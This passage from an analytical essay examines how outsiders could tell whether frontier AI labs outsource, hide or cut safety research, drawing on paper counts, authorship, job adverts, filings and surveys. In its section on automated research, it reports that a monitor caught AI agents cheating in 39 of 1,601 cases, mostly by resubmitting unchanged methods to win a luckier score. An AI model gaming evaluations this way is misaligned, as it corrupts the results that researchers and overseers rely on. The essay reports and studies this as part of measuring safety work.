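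With these paper counts, in-house work stays level if the published share falls from 50% to 30%. An analyst who knew the earlier share would only need to find out whether the later share is above or below 30%, which is easier than measuring it exactly.

Lead authorship doesn't distinguish outsourcing from secrecy. Suppose the lab's staff led 10 of the 20 joint papers and later 6 of the 24, so the lab's share of the leads fell from 50% to 25%. If in both periods the lab published half of the joint projects it led, the number it led fell from 20 to 12. If it published half at first but only a fifth later, the number rose from 20 to 30. Outsiders led 10 papers and later 18 in both cases, perhaps because there are now more outside researchers.

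A change in the subjects a lab publishes on is just as ambiguous, even when outsiders publish more on a subject the lab has dropped, because outsiders also take up subjects for their own reasons. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research doesn't need the largest models and suits academics who have to publish, so universities would probably do more of it whatever the labs did.

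### Six causes that can look alike

Outsourcing and secrecy are only two of the possible causes. The table shows the pattern that each cause would probably produce on its own.

| Cause | Paper counts | Lead authorship of joint papers | Subjects | Safety staff at the lab | Outside funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsourcing | In-house papers fall, joint papers hold up or rise | The lab leads fewer | Outsiders publish more on what the lab drops | Fewer researchers, more people managing outside work | More money, computing time or model access from the lab |
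| Secrecy | In-house papers fall, joint papers fall less | The lab leads fewer, if outside partners insist on publishing | Sensitive subjects shrink most | Steady or growing | No particular change |
| Cuts to safety work | Both fall | Little change | Subjects with the least commercial value shrink most | Fewer people | Steady or falling |
| Staff moved to product safety | In-house papers fall, system cards and misuse reports may grow | Little change | Towards testing and safeguards | Same total, fewer in research | No particular change |
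| Departures to nonprofits | In-house papers fall, joint papers may rise for a while | The lab leads fewer | Subjects leave with the people | Fewer people, and the leavers reappear at nonprofits | More from donors |
| A growing outside field | In-house papers steady, joint papers rise | The lab leads fewer | Outsiders publish more on most subjects | Steady or growing | More from governments and donors |

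Outsourcing, secrecy and staff departures have nearly the same effect on papers. They differ in what happens to the lab's staff and in who pays the outside researchers, but author lists don't reliably show either.

The causes can also occur together. A growing outside field can't explain the fall in in-house papers, but it could easily explain the rise in joint papers while secrecy explains the fall. Departures can also turn into outsourcing. If five researchers leave to found a nonprofit and the lab then pays them to continue their old project, the lab has outsourced it. If a charitable foundation pays them instead, the lab has lost them, even if they keep writing papers with their former colleagues.

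Budget cuts deserve more attention in this debate, because labs have taken on large fixed costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's contracts for computing capacity at $630 billion, 70% of which it can't cancel. If revenue disappoints, Anthropic will have to cut other spending, and research that doesn't improve a product would be an obvious candidate.

### When AI agents do the research

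Staff numbers would be a good way to tell these causes apart if each result still took roughly the same number of people, but AI agents are changing that. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents to work on ten faults in small open models, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Each agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

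Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated its score somewhat.

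The costs are clearer. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. This comparison leaves out the cost of the chips that train and test the models.

In the opening example, suppose each result used to take two researcher-years, so the 80 earlier results needed 160. If agents then halve the human time per result, 120 results need only 120 researcher-years. The lab has reduced its human effort by a quarter and published 40% fewer in-house papers, yet it has produced 50% more results. An analyst who checked the paper counts against the staff figures would see that both had fallen and wrongly conclude that the lab had retreated from in-house research.

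What counts as a finished result is also becoming unclear. Across all the runs, the agents in Chen and colleagues' project proposed 1,601 methods and wrote a short paper on each, but a count of public papers includes only the one about the whole project. The lab has published 100% of its results if the project counts as one result, but far less than 1% as papers of their own if each method counts. Counting methods would exaggerate the variety of the work, because 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, but counting projects wouldn't show how much the agents had tried.

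Agents could increase the number of public papers as well as reduce it. Delaney and colleagues mention that one reason companies leave research unpublished is that nobody wants to write the paper. An agent that has already written up every experiment removes much of that work, so a lab could publish many more papers without doing more research.

The paper by Chen and colleagues lists three people as authors, which doesn't show how much of the work the agents did. As with "Subliminal Learning", whether the lab led the paper depends on whether fellows count as staff. Chen belongs to both Anthropic and its fellowship programme but gives a New York University email address, so software that sorted authors by email address might credit the university with leading the paper.

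For now, the method works best on faults that already have a test. Research with no clear score is harder to hand to agents, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much safety research has no clear score. They warn that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A lab might then finish many more studies without learning proportionally more. A monitoring system did catch the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in case chance gave it a higher score.

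Agents may soon do much of the work on products too. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit covered only the ten faults in the study, so the comparison is weak evidence about alignment as a whole, but the result does make the number of safety staff at a lab a less reliable guide to how much safety work the lab does.

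### Staff numbers and job adverts

None of the frontier labs seems to publish a regular count of its safety researchers, though company-wide figures are easier to find. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee at the end of September 2026. If that revenue covers the previous twelve months, it implies a little over 5,000 employees, but not what share of them are safety researchers, which could be 2% or 20%.

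Job adverts give more detail. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings in its database collection *Leading AI companies*, updated on 25 November 2026. An analyst could sort the safety jobs into research, product safeguards and the management of outside partners. A lab that was outsourcing would probably advertise fewer research jobs and more jobs managing grants and contracts, while one that was becoming more secretive would have no reason to stop hiring researchers.

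Job adverts show what roles a company wants to fill rather than whom it employs. One advert can cover several posts, and a company can advertise a post without filling it. Adverts also don't show transfers, such as Google's plan to move about 90 people out of Google DeepMind. The archive doesn't cover Google DeepMind.

Following the people who wrote a lab's earlier in-house papers would be more informative. Their later papers, personal websites and professional profiles usually show where they work. If most have left for nonprofits, departures are the likely explanation. If most are still at the lab but have stopped publishing, the likely explanation is secrecy or a move into product work, and their job titles may show which. One person can do this for a frontier lab because its safety papers have few enough authors, though it takes a lot of work for a drug company with thousands.

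### Accounts, filings and computing budgets

Stock-market filings are the best new source of financial data. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. OpenAI filed confidentially in June (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race*), so its accounts may not become public unless it goes ahead with a share sale. Google DeepMind's costs are included in those of its parent company, Alphabet.

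Filings can give a fairly detailed breakdown of a company's costs. Epoch AI used filings from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026, to divide their spending into categories. The figures for Anthropic are estimates based on press reports.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
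| Computing for R&D | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Computing to serve users | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion for staff and everything else (30%) | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | Included above | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

Company accounts that separated safety from other R&D spending would help more than any count of papers to show whether safety research is outsourced. Accounting rules require a listed American company to report its total R&D spending, but not how much of it goes on safety. If a company did publish a safety figure, analysts would have to ask what it included and whom the company was trying to impress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety, because the company wants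 to look normal to investors. A lab might therefore define safety spending more narrowly for shareholders than for the public.

Financial ratios can also mislead in an industry that is growing this fast. One piece of evidence for the drug companies' retreat was that their R&D spending had fallen from the traditional 15–20% of sales to about 10%, as Rafols and colleagues report. A similar ratio for Anthropic would suggest an even faster retreat. On Epoch AI's estimates, the company's computing costs in 2025 were $6.8 billion, about 150% of its revenue. In the first half of 2026 they were $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), or 55% of revenue. The company spent more in six months than in the whole previous year, but its sales grew much faster. (The two figures may not cover quite the same costs.)

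Estimates of how labs divide their computing power are improving. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers how much five large developers use for research, training and serving users. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the final training of released models took only a small share of the R&D computing budget at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes to experiments, some of which are presumably about safety, but outsiders can't tell how many.

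Even a figure for safety's share of computing power could mislead, because that share could be tiny, or could shrink, while the research flourished. If training each of the 1,601 methods in the automated study had taken the standard half hour on one chip, the total would have been about 800 chip-hours, which is negligible for a company that spends billions. The figure is most useful for subjects that need large models, such as training a frontier model not to deceive.

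### Grants, assessors and surveys

Labs announce individual grant programmes and partnerships, but readers can't add these up to get yearly spending. For example, the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest alongside Accenture isn't a research fee. Rafols and colleagues cite a figure for British drug developers, who once estimated that they outsourced 25% of their R&D. A comparable estimate for safety research would require labs to report how much they paid outsiders, for what, and who could publish the results. If the labs refuse, the recipients could report the same details. These reports should also count free computing time and model access at a rough market price, since some assessors refuse payment but accept these.

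Embedded assessors can see more than anyone else outside the companies. METR, for example, has already seen Anthropic's internal data on headcount and computing power. None of the assessments announced so far seems to cover where safety research is done, but an assessor with that kind of access could find out quickly. It would need to know how many safety studies the lab finished in a year, how many it released and how many people worked on them. These totals would reveal little about any particular study, so a lab would struggle to justify redacting them on commercial grounds.

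Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as committing the company to embedded evaluators but not to slowing development unilaterally. If that is right, evaluators are probably the most realistic source of such figures from Anthropic.

A staff survey could estimate the published share without the company's help. Researchers would report anonymously how many safety studies they finished two years ago and how many of those the lab has since released. In the opening example, a random sample of about 40 finished studies would be enough to tell with reasonable confidence whether the lab publishes about 50% or about 20% of its results. A random sample would be difficult to get, because people whose papers the company blocked may be more eager to answer, confidentiality agreements could deter others, and several colleagues might report the same study. Nobody appears to have published such a survey at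 a frontier lab.

Analysts of the drug industry had better figures on money and projects, as the table shows.

| Evidence | Drug companies | Frontier labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research spending | Yearly R&D figures for each firm, such as about £7.4 billion at Pfizer in the mid-2000s | Company-wide figures or estimates, with no regular safety total |
| Staff | Employees at each firm, and reports of large layoffs | Company-wide figures, and job adverts at two labs |
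| Closures | Laboratory sites that visibly shut | Teams that can disband without closing a building |
| Outside work | An estimate of 25% for British developers, and some firms' own targets | Separate announcements of grants and partnerships |
| Projects | Drugs in development, and later registered trials | No list of safety studies |
| Access for outsiders | Mainly company reports, and documents from lawsuits | Embedded assessors since autumn 2026 |

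Layoffs were especially informative. Merck cut its workforce by an estimated 30% after merging with Schering-Plough in 2009, according to Rafols and colleagues. A cut that large almost certainly reduced capacity, although it doesn't show how much of the loss was in research. Frontier labs are growing so quickly that their total staff could double while their safety teams shrank.

### A workable way to track the labs

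Finke said the count of lab posts in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* accurately measures something with a doubtful connection to what matters. A tracking project could strengthen that connection by combining papers with evidence on people and money. It would also have to choose its rules before anyone looked at the trend.

The project should collect papers from one saved copy of an index, from arXiv, and from every website where a lab publishes research, including separate alignment sites. It should treat Google Brain and DeepMind as one organisation from the beginning and keep the affiliations printed on each paper, even if an author has since moved. Two people who can't see the company's name or the year should decide whether each paper is about safety and assign it a subject. Each year they should re-sort some old papers to check that their standards haven't drifted.

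Papers would then go into five groups: purely in-house, joint and led by the lab, joint and led by outsiders, written with the lab's fellows, and written entirely by outsiders who acknowledge the lab's money, computing time or model access. Giving papers written with fellows their own group avoids having to decide whether fellows are staff. The last group should include some of the contracted research. A paper on a large automated search, like the one by Chen and colleagues, would count once, with a note of how many experiments the agents ran.

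The baseline should include safety papers from other AI companies, and from universities and nonprofits without support from a frontier lab, to show whether a lab's joint share is rising faster than everyone else's. Even with this baseline, one lab publishes too few papers for a yearly comparison. If nothing had changed in the opening example, chance would still shift the joint share by at least as much as the move from 33% to 50% about one time in ten, and that imaginary lab publishes far more than the real ones. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers, or about ten per lab per year. At that rate, three labs would publish about 90 papers in three years. With 90 papers in each of two periods, the joint share would have to change by about 14 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

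Counts of lead authorship need to be corrected for team size, which the drug study did not do. If every author were equally likely to lead, a lab with half of the authors on 20 joint papers would lead about 10 of them. Suppose the lab does lead 10, but later leads only 6 of 24 papers on which it has 40% of the authors. We would expect it to lead 9.6, so it leads about 60% as many as expected. If its share of the authors had instead fallen to 25%, we would expect it to lead 6, and larger outside teams would explain the whole decline.

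To allow for embargoes and slow indexes, the project shouldn't treat a year as complete until about 18 months after it ends. The models used in each paper also give a rough date for the experiments. If the usual age of the newest model in a lab's papers rises from four months at publication to ten, the lab is probably holding papers back for longer. The comparison should use only papers that test the lab's own models, because researchers often choose older open models for other reasons.

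Finally, the project should announce in advance what would count against outsourcing. If a lab's in-house safety papers keep pace with the baseline, a growing number of joint papers wouldn't count as evidence of outsourcing. If in-house papers fall behind for at least two complete years, the project should look at the people who wrote the earlier ones and at the outside work the lab supports. It could reject outsourcing as the main cause if at least three-quarters of those authors were still doing safety research at the lab, and if outside work on the same subjects with the lab's money or access hadn't grown. (Three-quarters is an arbitrary threshold, but choosing it beforehand stops anyone from adjusting it to fit the result.)

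If most of the authors had moved to other work or left, and lab-supported research on their old subjects had grown by a similar amount, outsourcing would be the best explanation. The researchers should still check whether agents had taken over the work inside the lab, by asking an assessor or looking for new adverts for people to run automated research. Many real cases will probably be mixed, with some authors leaving, others no longer publishing and a few new grants going to outsiders. In those cases, the project should report each change separately and leave the cause undecided.
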